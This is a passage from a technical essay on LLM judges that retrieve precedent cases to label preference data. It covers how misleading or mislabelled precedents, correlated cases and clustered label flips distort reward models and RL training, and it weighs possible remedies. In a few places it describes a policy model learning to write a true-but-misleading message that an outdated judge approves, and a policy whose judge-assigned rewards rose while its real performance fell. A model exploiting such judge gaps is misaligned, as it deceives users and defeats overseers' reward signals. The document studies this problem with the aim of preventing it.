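A judge can choose the wrong label even when one of the retrieved cases has the right one. In one example, the query was a sentence from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru about everyone benefiting as the economy improves. The right label was "market regulation", which the fourth of the eight retrieved examples had, but Mistral-7B gave the label of the nearest example, "economic growth". To find the cause, a developer could show the model the fourth example alone. If the model still answered wrongly, it would be misapplying a good case, but if it answered correctly, the other seven examples probably caused the error.

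### When retrieval is worth using

Finding faults doesn't settle whether the judge would do better without retrieval. Let r be the probability that retrieval succeeds, a the judge's accuracy when it does, and b its accuracy when it fails. Its overall accuracy with retrieval is then ra + (1 − r)b. If its accuracy without retrieval is z, and a is greater than b, retrieval helps only when

r > (z − b) / (a − b)

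With a = 0.90, b = 0.60 and z = 0.75, r must exceed 0.5 for retrieval to improve accuracy. Accuracy rises to 0.81 if retrieval succeeds 70% of the time and falls to 0.72 if it succeeds 40% of the time.

A better judge can move this threshold in either direction. If it applies the written rules well enough to raise z to 0.85, r must exceed 0.83. If it instead ignores bad cases well enough to raise b to 0.72, r only needs to exceed 0.17. A developer who switches to a stronger model should therefore remeasure all three accuracies.

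The formula assumes that z is the same whether or not retrieval would have succeeded. That is unlikely in a moral case bank, since familiar questions probably have more precedents and are also easier to judge without them. It is safer to measure z separately for the two groups. Retrieval then helps when its gain on the first group outweighs its loss on the second:

r(a − z₁) > (1 − r)(z₂ − b)

Here z₁ is the accuracy without retrieval on cases where retrieval would succeed, and z₂ is the same for cases where it would fail.

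Two studies give rough values for the simpler formula. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on eight classification tasks with no examples, with correctly labelled examples, and with examples whose labels were all reversed. Mishra and colleagues swapped the written definitions of two categories and scored Llama-3.3-70B against the new definitions. The model received either no examples, retrieved examples with their old labels, or the same examples with updated labels. The last column shows the break-even formula applied to their results.

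| Task | No examples (z) | Correct labels (a) | Wrong or old labels (b) | r must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight classification tasks (accuracy) | 0.695 | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.63 |
| Reports of political violence (F1) | 0.562 | 0.793 | 0.392 | 0.42 |
| Protest articles (F1) | 0.470 | 0.597 | 0.279 | 0.60 |
| Manifesto sentences (F1) | 0.420 | 0.563 | 0.433 | 0 |

In these tests, "success" means the examples have correct labels. The last three thresholds are approximate because F1 is not accuracy. In two of those three tasks, using outdated cases was clearly worse than using none. A developer who rewrites a rule but can't yet update the affected cases may get better results by switching those cases off.

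These are severe cases because every affected label was wrong at once. Mishra and colleagues point out that their tests don't show how models respond to a single mislabelled example, which would be more common in a reasonably well-kept bank.

### Irrelevant and misleading examples

Retrieval can also fail by returning correctly decided cases that are irrelevant to the query. Using random examples gives a rough idea of the effect. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, tested this on a moderation system with up to 94 categories at its most detailed level. Their stored items included rules and past failures as well as decided cases. The table compares their results for Qwen3-8B with those of Mishra and colleagues for Llama-3.3-70B.

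| Task | Measure | No examples | Random | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production moderation | Accuracy | 0.467 | 0.570 | 0.821 |
| Reports of political violence | F1 | 0.704 | 0.732 | 0.806 |
| Manifesto sentences | F1 | 0.485 | 0.490 | 0.570 |
| Protest articles | F1 | 0.652 | 0.610 | 0.639 |

Random examples helped considerably in production moderation, perhaps because even an unrelated example shows how the operator draws fine distinctions. When b is higher than z, as it is here, retrieval helps no matter how often it fails. On the protest articles, by contrast, random examples lowered the score, and even retrieved examples left it slightly below the score with no examples.

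Retrieving more items can also lower accuracy. In Sun and Zhang's test, accuracy was 65.8% with one item, 82.1% with ten and 79.2% with thirty. Retrieval also raised the share of harmless messages that the system wrongly flagged, from 6.4% to 7.1%.

A case like C or D is worse than a random one because it looks relevant. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of choosing examples for ten models that judged 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky. The models wrongly flagged 13.6% of safe posts when they saw typical examples of each violation, 17.2% with random examples and 28.7% with the examples nearest to each post. Much of the increase came from the label "rude", which the models wrongly applied 523 times with typical examples and 1,247 times with the nearest ones.

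The design probably made the problem worse, which weakens what looks like strong evidence against retrieval. For each violation label, the program fetched the ten nearest posts that Bluesky had flagged. The safe examples were just ten posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. A harmless but blunt post would therefore be judged alongside many similar posts that broke the rules and few, if any, that didn't. Fetching the nearest safe posts as well might have removed much of the effect.

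Some of the stored decisions were also doubtful. Majumdar and colleagues reviewed 1,000 posts that Bluesky had flagged and judged about 16% of them safe. Still, Gemini 3.5 flagged fewer than 6% of the random posts however the examples were chosen, while Llama 4 flagged 23.1% with typical examples and 49.2% with the nearest ones. Some current models are evidently much less affected by misleading examples than others.

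Retrieved examples can also change how often a model flags posts without helping it tell harmful posts from harmless ones. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models that return a choice or a probability instead of text. Examples generally helped one model, Jev, make this distinction, but often changed only the share of posts that the other, Laya, flagged. A developer who looks only at accuracy could mistake such a change for better judgment, especially if the test set contains many violations.

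Small models are especially easy to mislead when every example has the same label. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) found that this reduced accuracy to 12% or less in models of up to 8 billion parameters. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) found that rewording examples could lower accuracy substantially even when their labels stayed correct, particularly in smaller models and on harder tasks.

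In the most dramatic result, from *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), accuracy fell from 68.1% to 26.5% when retrieved examples replaced random ones. This is weak evidence about moral cases, because the test appears to have involved solving problems and the figure covers only settings where using examples had already done worse than using none. Accuracy also recovered when the retrieved examples were cut to the same total length as the random ones, so prompt length was probably the main cause.

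### Why five cases may count as one

Fetching several cases should protect the judge from one bad case, but only if the cases tend to mislead it independently. Suppose each of five cases points the right way 70% of the time. If they are independent, the chance that at least three do so is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

A majority vote is therefore right 83.7% of the time. If all five are near-copies, they are right or wrong together, and the vote is right only 70% of the time.

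Three near-copies among the five cases are enough to lose the whole benefit. They always form a majority, so the other two cases can't change the result and accuracy is again 70%. With two near-copies and three independent cases, accuracy is 78.4%.

Lu and colleagues measured the effect of near-copies in their moderation library, which they kept at 40,000 cases. As the share of cases with at least one near-copy rose from 0 to 75%, the average F1 across labels fell from 83.8% to 69.5%. Correlated votes and having fewer distinct cases to retrieve both contributed to that loss.

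Cases can also share errors without resembling one another, since the same panel, with the same blind spot, may have decided them all, or one model may have written all their reasons. The search can also cause a shared error. If it retrieves five cases because each mentions a dead dog, all five may be correct decisions about a different question from the one being judged.

Voting among retrieved cases improves accuracy when each case is more likely to be right than wrong, and reduces it when each is more likely to be wrong. For example, if independent cases point to the right answer only 40% of the time, a majority of five does so only 31.7% of the time. A developer can give each group of near-copies a single vote and note when all the accepted precedents come from the same panel, but neither step corrects a search that uses the wrong criteria.

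Using several judges has the same weakness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that one specialised model made with high confidence. When three language models scored the same items, their median score matched the wrong answer on 73.

### What a theorem about nearest neighbours promises

There is a well-known mathematical reason to trust similar cases. In *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (1967), Thomas Cover and Peter Hart studied the simplest possible rule, which copies the label of the single nearest case. They proved that with two classes, as the number of stored cases grows without limit, its error rate E approaches a value that satisfies

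R ≤ E ≤ 2R(1 − R)

R is the lowest error rate that any method could achieve with the same information about each case. If R is 0.10, copying the nearest case's label would be wrong at most 18% of the time with an unlimited number of stored cases.

If 90% of cases with a certain description deserve the label "wrong" and 10% deserve "fine", the best possible judge always answers "wrong" and errs 10% of the time. A judge who copies the label of an earlier case with the same description errs whenever the two cases deserve different labels, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the mix varies from one description to another, the average error from copying can be lower than the formula gives but not higher.

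The argument only works if the nearest case is practically identical to the query. Cover and Hart could assume this because their stored cases come from the same source as the queries and become ever denser. A moral case bank never gets close to that density around a novel dilemma. If 20 yes-or-no facts could matter, they can combine in more than a million ways, and 5,000 cases cover at most 0.5% of those combinations. Real requests fall into common patterns, so the bank will cover a larger share of them than that figure suggests. But the theorem gives no guarantee for the father's message, whose nearest neighbour is a condolence card.

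Even a narrow subject can need many cases. Doubling Lu and colleagues' library from 20,000 cases to 40,000 still raised average F1 from 78.4% to 83.8%. Mishra and colleagues found that some of their gains depended on very close neighbours. When they excluded examples from the same manifesto as the query, Llama's F1 fell from 0.570 to 0.524.

R also depends on what the embedding preserves. If it doesn't record whether the patient is competent, cases that deserve opposite verdicts look identical. If half of the stored patients are competent, R could then be as high as 0.5, and adding cases would never reduce it. R is also high where reviewers disagree, because an identical case might have received the opposite verdict.

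### Rejecting distant cases

An obvious remedy is to ignore cases below a minimum similarity and judge without them. Suppose the threshold discards a share c of the failed retrievals and, by mistake, a share d of the successful ones. The change in accuracy is

(1 − r) × c × (z − b) − r × d × (a − z)

The first part is the gain from avoiding misleading cases, and the second is the loss from discarding good ones. With the earlier values of a, b and z, and r = 0.6, a threshold that discards half of the failures and a fifth of the successes raises accuracy from 78.0% to 79.2%.

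If similarity does not predict relevance, the threshold discards successes and failures at the same rate, and the formula reduces to c times the difference between z and the current accuracy. The threshold then helps only if retrieval was already lowering accuracy overall, in which case turning retrieval off would be better. Thresholds tuned for each case, as in CaseLaw, avoid this problem when there are enough labelled cases.

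The same formula covers the applicability check, which can reject the condolence card despite its high similarity. Developers can estimate c and d by having people mark which of the retrieved cases apply.

### Falling back to the written rules

When no case passes the filter, the judge can decide from the rule set alone. This is sensible for an ordinary safety question but less helpful for a moral dilemma that the rules leave open. Accuracy on questions with no retrieved case will probably be lower than the judge's average without retrieval.

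Because of the fallback, the training data also contain labels made in two ways. A small change in similarity could decide whether a message is judged by the panel's standard or by the model's own reading of "be kind". The developer should record which method produced each label and compare the two methods on cases that have precedents. If they often disagree, the developer should put little trust in the fallback labels for novel cases.

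Keeping the rules in the prompt beside the cases can also partly protect against bad decisions, though how much it helps varies. When Mishra and colleagues removed the written definitions from their label-swapping test, the share of Llama-3.3-70B's answers that moved to the other category rose from 9% to 71% for manifesto sentences and from 20% to 69% for protest articles, but only from 79% to 89% for reports of violence.

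### Sending cases to people

CaseLaw refers a post to a person when no stored case is similar enough. A moral case bank could also refer cases whose precedents conflict without explanation or whose descriptions are unstable.

The judge's own confidence is another possible trigger. Mazzoni and Failla measured what share of decisions had a confidence of at least 0.8 and how many of those were correct. Jev's confidence was useful for choosing posts to review in several tests, although it did not consistently match its accuracy. Laya's confidence was less useful. A developer has to test each judge's confidence before relying on it.

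If 10,000 of 100,000 pairs have no precedent and go to human reviewers, at three minutes each, the work takes 500 hours. A developer short of reviewers may be tempted to leave these pairs out of the training data.

Dropping the hard pairs makes the labels look better than they are. Suppose the judge is right on 92% of the ordinary pairs and 65% of the 10,000 hard ones, or 89.3% overall. Without the hard pairs, measured accuracy rises to 92%, although the judge hasn't improved. The training data now contain few of the dilemmas the case bank was built for, and users will still bring them to the trained model. Lu and colleagues count a referred post as a miss when they calculate recall, so a system can't raise its recall by declining difficult posts. It can still raise its precision that way, and a developer should therefore always report precision together with the share of cases the system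 decided.

If people have time to review only 2,000 of the hard pairs, the developer should choose them at random. Hard pairs then make up 2.2% of the training data instead of 10%, and giving each one five times the weight restores the original balance. This doesn't work if reviewers pick the pairs they find easiest, or if the developer discards every pair they disagree on. Disputed pairs can stay in the data with graded labels. Reviewed decisions should also go into the case bank, so that the next similar question has a precedent.

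Reviewers also need to see a random sample of the labels that the judge did not refer. If the judge accepts the condolence card as a close match and confidently prefers Response 1, it will not refer that label.

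## What wrong labels do to the reward and the trained model

Some wrong labels will get past every check and into the training data. They do fairly little harm if they are scattered at random, but the same number concentrated on one kind of question can teach the model the opposite of what reviewers decided.

### How flipped labels shrink the reward gap

In the Bradley–Terry model, if people prefer one response to another with probability p, the reward gap between the two is log(p / (1 − p)). If reviewers would choose the truthful message to the father 90% of the time, the correct gap is log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20.

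Suppose the judge's mistakes reverse a random share e of the labels. This share is the flip rate. The truthful message gets the label if reviewers would choose it and no flip occurs, or if they would reject it and a flip does occur:

observed share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the truthful message gets 74% of the labels. A reward model that fits these labels gives it a lead of log(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05, which is less than half the correct lead. The truthful message still scores higher at any flip rate below 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the lead changes sign.

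More data can make up for randomly flipped labels. When people are almost evenly split on a pair, the number of labels needed to detect their preference grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate. A flip rate of 0.2 therefore requires about 2.8 times as many labels as a flip rate of zero.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested reward learning with 300,000 labels, 33.6% of them reversed by noise. The scaling trend found with clean labels persisted, though the fit was slightly looser. The study suggests that with noisy labels, more comparisons are needed before the trend emerges clearly. The noise was fairly mild for its size because it came from the Bradley–Terry model itself, which mostly flips pairs whose responses are about equally good.

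*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) ran a harsher test by replacing training labels with random ones. The reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark was 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random, 75.7% when half were, and 53.2% when all were. A random label is still right about half the time, so the share of wrong labels was roughly half the share of random ones. Raising the random share from a quarter to a half barely changed accuracy on safety questions (88.5% to 87.8%) but lowered it more on difficult chat questions (67.8% to 63.6%). Moral dilemmas probably behave more like the difficult chat questions, because the better response is seldom obvious.

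### When the errors fall in one place

Now suppose that 20% of the labels are still wrong, but all the errors are in one third of the cases, where the flip rate is 0.6.

| Cases | Flip rate | Labels for the truthful message | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, errors spread evenly | 0.2 | 74% | 1.05 |
| The affected third | 0.6 | 42% | −0.32 |
| The other two thirds | 0 | 90% | 2.20 |

In the affected third, the reward model learns to prefer the false message. Collecting more labels from the same judge would only strengthen that preference.

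Retrieval tends to produce errors of this kind because similar queries fetch the same bad case. If someone recorded case B as "fine", the mistake could affect every request to hide bad news from a competent parent. A judge without a case bank can also repeat a mistake, for instance by always reading "be kind" too generously. But one wrong entry in a bank can create a cluster of errors that the judge would not have made without it.

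An ordinary audit can miss clustered errors, because a random sample would show about 20% wrong labels whether the errors were clustered or scattered. The developer should instead group the labels by the stored cases they relied on and check some from each group. In a group with a flip rate of 0.6, a sample of 20 labels would contain about 12 errors.

To learn the reversal, the reward model must also be able to distinguish the affected cases from the rest. If it can't, it learns from the average across all cases, which is 74% support for the truthful message, and keeps the right preference. A more capable reward model could learn the exception, particularly if the affected cases share an obvious feature such as a pet. Better reward models may therefore give less protection against clustered errors.

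Flip rates above 0.5 do occur. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human preferences contradicted the true reward in 55% of comparisons in one robot-control dataset and 60% in another. Moral judgments have no true reward to check against, so a developer would find it harder to notice a flip rate this high.

AI labels are also wrong more often on some pairs than others. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model's labels on pairs of summaries with human labels. Both the model's labels and a reward model trained on AI labels were less accurate on pairs where the human annotators had been less confident. Some of the disagreements with human labels may reflect real ambiguity rather than mistakes by the model.

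### Whether more accurate labels train better models

Lee and colleagues tested how label accuracy affects a trained model's summaries. They trained two policy models with labels from the same judge under different prompts. The judge agreed with human preferences on 76.1% of pairs with a plain prompt and 78.0% with detailed instructions and written reasoning. People preferred the summaries from the model trained with the detailed prompt's labels 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length.

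That is a large effect for a difference of 1.9 points. The prompts may also have changed which pairs the judge got wrong. Lee and colleagues caution that two policies are too few for a firm conclusion. The reward model used to train the worse policy matched human preferences on 77.9% of held-out pairs, compared with 74.2% for the one used to train the better policy, so a developer who chose the more accurate reward model would have ended up with the worse policy.

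More recent work finds a similarly loose connection. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, using various language models as judges to grade the responses against written criteria. They used GRPO, in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and is trained to favour those that score above the group's average. Three frontier models graded the trained models' responses, and their grades were also the standard for measuring each judge's accuracy.

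On difficult medical questions, two of the judges, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B, agreed with this standard equally well, with an F1 of about 0.76. Training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best policy models. Training with Qwen3 8B, which was grading a copy of itself, left the policy model worse than before. Plesner and colleagues don't identify the cause. One possibility is that a judge scores answers too highly when they contain faults it tends to produce itself.

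An inaccurate judge can still harm training. One small model scored well below its starting point after training with a judge whose F1 was 0.54. But the result with Gemma and Qwen suggests that a developer choosing between two reasonably accurate judges should run a small training test with each.

A less accurate judge can train a better model. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), judges gave each criterion either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. With the stronger judge, ratings were less accurate than verdicts in all four settings, yet they produced the better policy model in seven of eight comparisons. This is likely because ratings produce fewer ties, and the model learns nothing from a GRPO group in which all responses get the same reward.

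A case bank that records only "fine" or "wrong" will often produce such ties. The graded and pairwise labels discussed earlier would help break them.

### Why some wrong labels do more harm than others

In *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (Sumers, Marino and colleagues, 2023), raising label accuracy made the trained agent worse. The agent moved around a simulated house and picked up objects. After each attempt, a model that reads images labeled the final view with the name of the object the agent was holding. The researchers then retrained the agent to associate that name with what it did, and tested whether it could lift any of ten objects on request.

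When the labelling model got only the image and a question, 54.7% of its labels contained the right name. When it also got 32 worked examples, this rose to 77.2%, but the agent's success rate fell from 64.4% to 52.9%.

The wrong labels explain this. Without examples, the labelling model often gave a name outside the ten the agent would be tested on. Such labels were useless but nearly harmless. The examples taught the model to answer with one of the ten names, so it guessed when it was unsure. It might label a plane a car, and the agent would then learn the wrong meaning of "car".

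Sumers and colleagues distinguish accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, from precision, the share that are correct among labels naming one of the ten objects. Precision predicted the agent's success far better than accuracy did. The examples also made the model's confidence more informative. Discarding the least confident half of the labels made with examples raised success from 52.9% to 78.6%. Doing the same with labels made without examples raised it only from 64.4% to 66.1%.

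A judge with a case bank can make the same kind of mistake if it must answer even when no precedent applies. The comparison is only partial, because the agent learned by imitation and its objects had correct names. The agent also lost little by discarding uncertain labels, since it had many attempts with each object, whereas dilemmas are rare.

### Noisy rewards during reinforcement learning

Errors can also enter when a judge scores responses during training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a simple account of what happens under GRPO. They define

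J = (share of good responses the judge approves) − (share of bad responses it approves)

If b is the share of bad responses the policy model writes to a prompt, then b changes at the rate

−η × (J / σ) × b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is above zero, bad responses die out, and noise only slows this down. If J is below zero, they take over.

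A judge that approves 90% of truthful messages and 70% of false ones is very lenient, but its J is still positive, at 0.2, so it pushes the policy model in the right direction. If the judge has the same error rate e on good and bad responses, J is 1 − 2e. A 20% error rate spread evenly across questions gives a J of 0.6. In the affected third of the earlier example, the error rate is 60% and J is −0.2. The theory therefore predicts that the model will become more honest on most questions and less honest on the ones where retrieval fails.

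Rad and colleagues found the predicted switch at J = 0 when they trained a model to write Python code with artificial noise. Their theory treats each prompt separately, but what a real model learns from one prompt affects how it responds to others. Honest behaviour learned elsewhere could partly correct the affected third, or the dishonesty could spread. The theory also predicts that among equally good responses, the one the model already favoured will displace the rest, which would be a drawback for dilemmas with several decent answers.

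*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) measured how many wrong test results training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and, with a set probability (the noise rate), reversed the test results for a whole group of responses. Without noise, the final score was 89.0%. The score stayed within 1 point of that at noise rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. Results varied between runs, so the true loss at 20% noise could be almost 3 points.

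These results are less reassuring for a case bank than they look, because the program drew new noise each time a problem came up. A problem with reversed rewards on one pass would usually have correct ones on the next. But a judge that retrieves the same misleading case for the same prompt makes the same error on every pass. The researchers state that their controlled tests do not cover persistent errors of this kind.

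They came closer to such errors when they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy model reached 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's rewards kept rising. There was only one run with each judge, but the decline shows why a developer can't rely on the judge's own scores to monitor training and needs people to read some of the responses.

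### Retrieving cases while the model trains

Labelling everything once, before training, lets the developer inspect, correct and reuse the labels, but the reward model becomes outdated as the policy model changes.

Lee and colleagues compared this approach with direct scoring, using a judge of the same size for both. On summaries, people preferred the model trained with direct scoring 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. The gain may come from avoiding a reward model that becomes outdated as the policy model changes, from avoiding the reward model's own errors, or from both.

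A judge with a case bank can also score responses directly, but it has the same weakness as a reward model because its cases were collected earlier. Suppose the policy model starts writing a third kind of message, which tells the father that the dog "isn't in any pain". The statement is true but meant to mislead him. If the bank contains only flat lies and plain truths, the search may return cases about truthful messages, and the judge may approve. The policy model would then learn to write more messages like this one. Reinforcement learning favors responses that score well, so it is likely to find such gaps.

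The prompts offer some protection, since developers usually choose them in advance. Whatever the assistant writes, the father is still ill and competent, and the question is still whether to deceive him. A developer can therefore search once for each prompt and store the results before training begins, which also saves computation. With 10,000 prompts, eight responses to each and three passes through the data, checking 15 cases for every response would take 3.6 million calls to the judge, compared with 150,000 for checking them once per prompt.

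The stored cases won't cover issues that only a new response raises, such as a statement that is true but misleading. A reasonable compromise is to add a second search based on the response and track how often it finds a stored case that applies. If that share falls during training, the policy model is producing responses that the stored cases cover less well, and people should decide some of the new cases before training continues.

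### Reading rewards from stored neighbours

*Sample Efficient Alignment Learning With Episodic Control* (Do, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes ALEC, the closest existing system to one that reads a reward directly from a bank of past cases. A language model writes responses and a reward model scores them. ALEC then stores embeddings of the text at several points in each response, along with the score rather than a decision, and reduces the score for earlier points. Building the whole memory takes only 1,000 calls to the reward model.

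To answer a new prompt, the language model proposes 15 ways to continue. The program embeds the text with each continuation and estimates its value from the nearest stored texts:

value = (s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … )

where each s is a cosine similarity and each v a stored value. If one neighbour has a similarity of 0.9 and a value of 1, and another has a similarity of 0.6 and a value of −1, the estimate is 0.2. ALEC picks the continuation with the highest estimate if it leads the runner-up by a wide enough margin. Otherwise it uses the one that the language model itself considers most probable.

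Averaged over harmlessness, helpfulness and summary tasks, ALEC's responses beat the unaided model's in 55–60% of comparisons, depending on the language model. Methods that trained a separate scorer on the same small number of rewards won 44–52%. The reward model that supplied the stored values also judged these comparisons, so the results show that ALEC reproduces that model's preferences, including any mistaken ones.

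Two features of ALEC would need changing for moral cases. Its test of certainty uses the margin between estimates and ignores how close the neighbours are, so a judgement based on irrelevant cases could count as certain. Also, when ALEC stores a new value, it adjusts the values of similar texts towards it. This adjustment and a careful choice of which responses to store first together raised its harmlessness score from 53.5% to 60.9% with one model. But the adjustment would also spread a wrong decision to neighbouring cases, even if they differed in something as important as competence.

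ALEC chooses among responses as the model writes them and never changes the model, so it can't show what happens when a policy model trains against a memory and learns where its gaps are. *Agentic Episodic Control* (2026) combines a memory of past experience with reinforcement learning, and reports that agents learned from two to six times less data in simple text-based games. Those games have clear goals, so a bad memory soon leads to visible failure.

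### The missing experiment

A search of preprints from 2025 to November 2026 found no study that trains a policy model on labels from a moral judge that retrieves precedents. The search was narrow, and companies don't publish all their work, so such a study may exist. For now, we can only infer the effect on a trained model from related subjects.

Two studies come fairly close. *LegalEvolver* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that searches for legal material and predicts judgments. It compares successful and failed attempts at the same case to derive criteria for good searches, which then guide the training. *RePolicy* (2026) trains a safety judge to retrieve the applicable written rules from a library, rather than past decisions, before it decides.

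The missing experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could train three copies of a model on the same prompts, each with labels from a different judge. One judge would have written rules alone, another would have fixed examples, and the third would retrieve cases from the bank. A panel that had not built the bank would then compare the models' responses to new dilemmas. Researchers could also train a fourth copy on labels from the retrieving judge, with a few deliberately wrong cases in its bank, to see how far a clustered error spreads.

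### Giving doubtful labels less weight

Until someone runs that experiment, developers have to choose remedies on indirect evidence. One is to let confident labels count for more. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small model on 30% of a set of human preferences and had it label the other pairs. If the small model's scores for two responses differ by g, the pair gets the weight

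weight = 2 × (σ(g) − 0.5)

A gap of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.24, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91. On average, larger models trained with these weights scored about 5 percentage points higher than models trained on unweighted labels, whether those labels came from the small model or from people. In another comparison, a model trained with weighting scored 72.3%, and one trained on only the most confident 30% of pairs scored 68.5%.

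The score is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model rated the trained model's response above the response from the version it started from. Each result comes from a single run. The datasets covered ordinary helpfulness, harmlessness and summaries. The evidence is good enough to make weighting worth trying, but we can conclude little from it about dilemmas.

Weighting labels by confidence works only if the judge is less confident when it is wrong. In the affected third of the earlier example, 58% of labels favour the false message. If those labels get half weight, the truthful message's share rises from 42% to 59%, and the sign is right again. If the judge is instead more confident in its wrong labels, and the correct ones get half weight, the share falls to 27%. The condolence card in case D could easily make the judge more confident in a wrong label, because it is so similar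 to the father's message. The weight should therefore depend on whether applicable precedents agree and whether people have reviewed them, not on similarity.

Soft labels, the graded labels described earlier, limit how far a wrong label pushes two scores apart, which makes them a sensible default for a small bank. They don't repair a cluster of errors, because each wrong label still pushes the scores in the wrong direction.

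### Correcting for the flip rate

If a developer knows the flip rate, it is possible to undo its average effect by rearranging the earlier formula:

p = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

An observed share of 0.74 and a flip rate of 0.2 give back the original 0.9. Noise-corrected losses do this during training. One version, which Afzali and colleagues include in their tests, is

loss = [(1 − e) × ℓ(d) − e × ℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2e), where ℓ(d) = −log σ(d)

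Here d is the score of the response labelled better minus the score of the other. The second term subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels.

When errors are clustered, correcting with the average rate makes the estimates worse. In the affected third, a correction for e = 0.2 changes the observed 0.42 to 0.37, which is further from the true value of 0.9. In the other two thirds, it changes 0.90 to 1.17, which is not a possible probability. Using the local rate of 0.6 would recover 0.9 in the affected third, but people would have to check labels there to learn that rate, and they could then fix the bad case instead.

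*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also criticizes most corrections for assuming uniform error rates, when preference errors typically depend on the example. Tests of these corrections often make the same assumption. For example, *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), which proposes another noise-resistant loss, flipped 10–40% of labels at random in an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits.

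Afzali and colleagues' results also give little reason to expect much from correction alone. When they used the small model's labels without confidence weights, training with the noise-corrected loss gave averages of 55.5% in one family of models and 74.6% in another, compared with 57.9% and 74.8% with the ordinary loss.

### Training on easy pairs first

Lin and colleagues reduce label errors by controlling how the pairs are made. They prompt a model to write one deliberately good response and one deliberately bad one, so the label is known without a judge. Training starts with these pairs, moves on to pairs of a deliberate response and an ordinary one, and ends with pairs of ordinary responses, which a judge has to label. With this method, GPT-4o preferred the trained 2-billion-parameter model to the original 92% of the time for harmlessness, up from 83%, and 93% of the time for helpfulness,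 up from 86%.

Three quarters of the labels came from the prompts instead of the judge, so cleaner labels may explain part of the gain. For the father's message, a developer could safely use prompts to make and label pairs of truthful messages, one gentle and one cruel. But pairing a truthful message with a false one this way would build in an answer to the question the case bank is supposed to settle.

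### Relabelling when a case changes

When reviewers overrule a case, the reward model keeps what it learned from the old labels. The developer has to find the labels that relied on that case, using the stored lists of accepted precedents, then have the judge decide those pairs again and retrain the reward model. Pairs that had no precedent before may also need new labels, because the replacement decision could apply to them.

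After a wrong label is corrected, the policy model needs further training, since it has already learned to write responses that scored well under the old label. Scoring responses during training speeds this up, because the next reward reflects the corrected label, but it doesn't undo earlier updates. To find out whether the behaviour has changed, people should read the model's responses to similar prompts that were never used in training.

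*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses automatic relabelling for reward models that grade steps of reasoning, correcting labels at the start and refining selected ones as training proceeds. This is less suitable for a moral case bank, because a judge that decides a pair again with the same wrong precedent will probably make the same mistake, so people have to correct the precedent first.

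If case B affected 600 of 100,000 labels, relabeling them would take little time. Retraining the reward model and the policy model costs far more, so developers will probably wait until several cases have been overruled before retraining. In the meantime, they can give the affected labels no weight in any new training.
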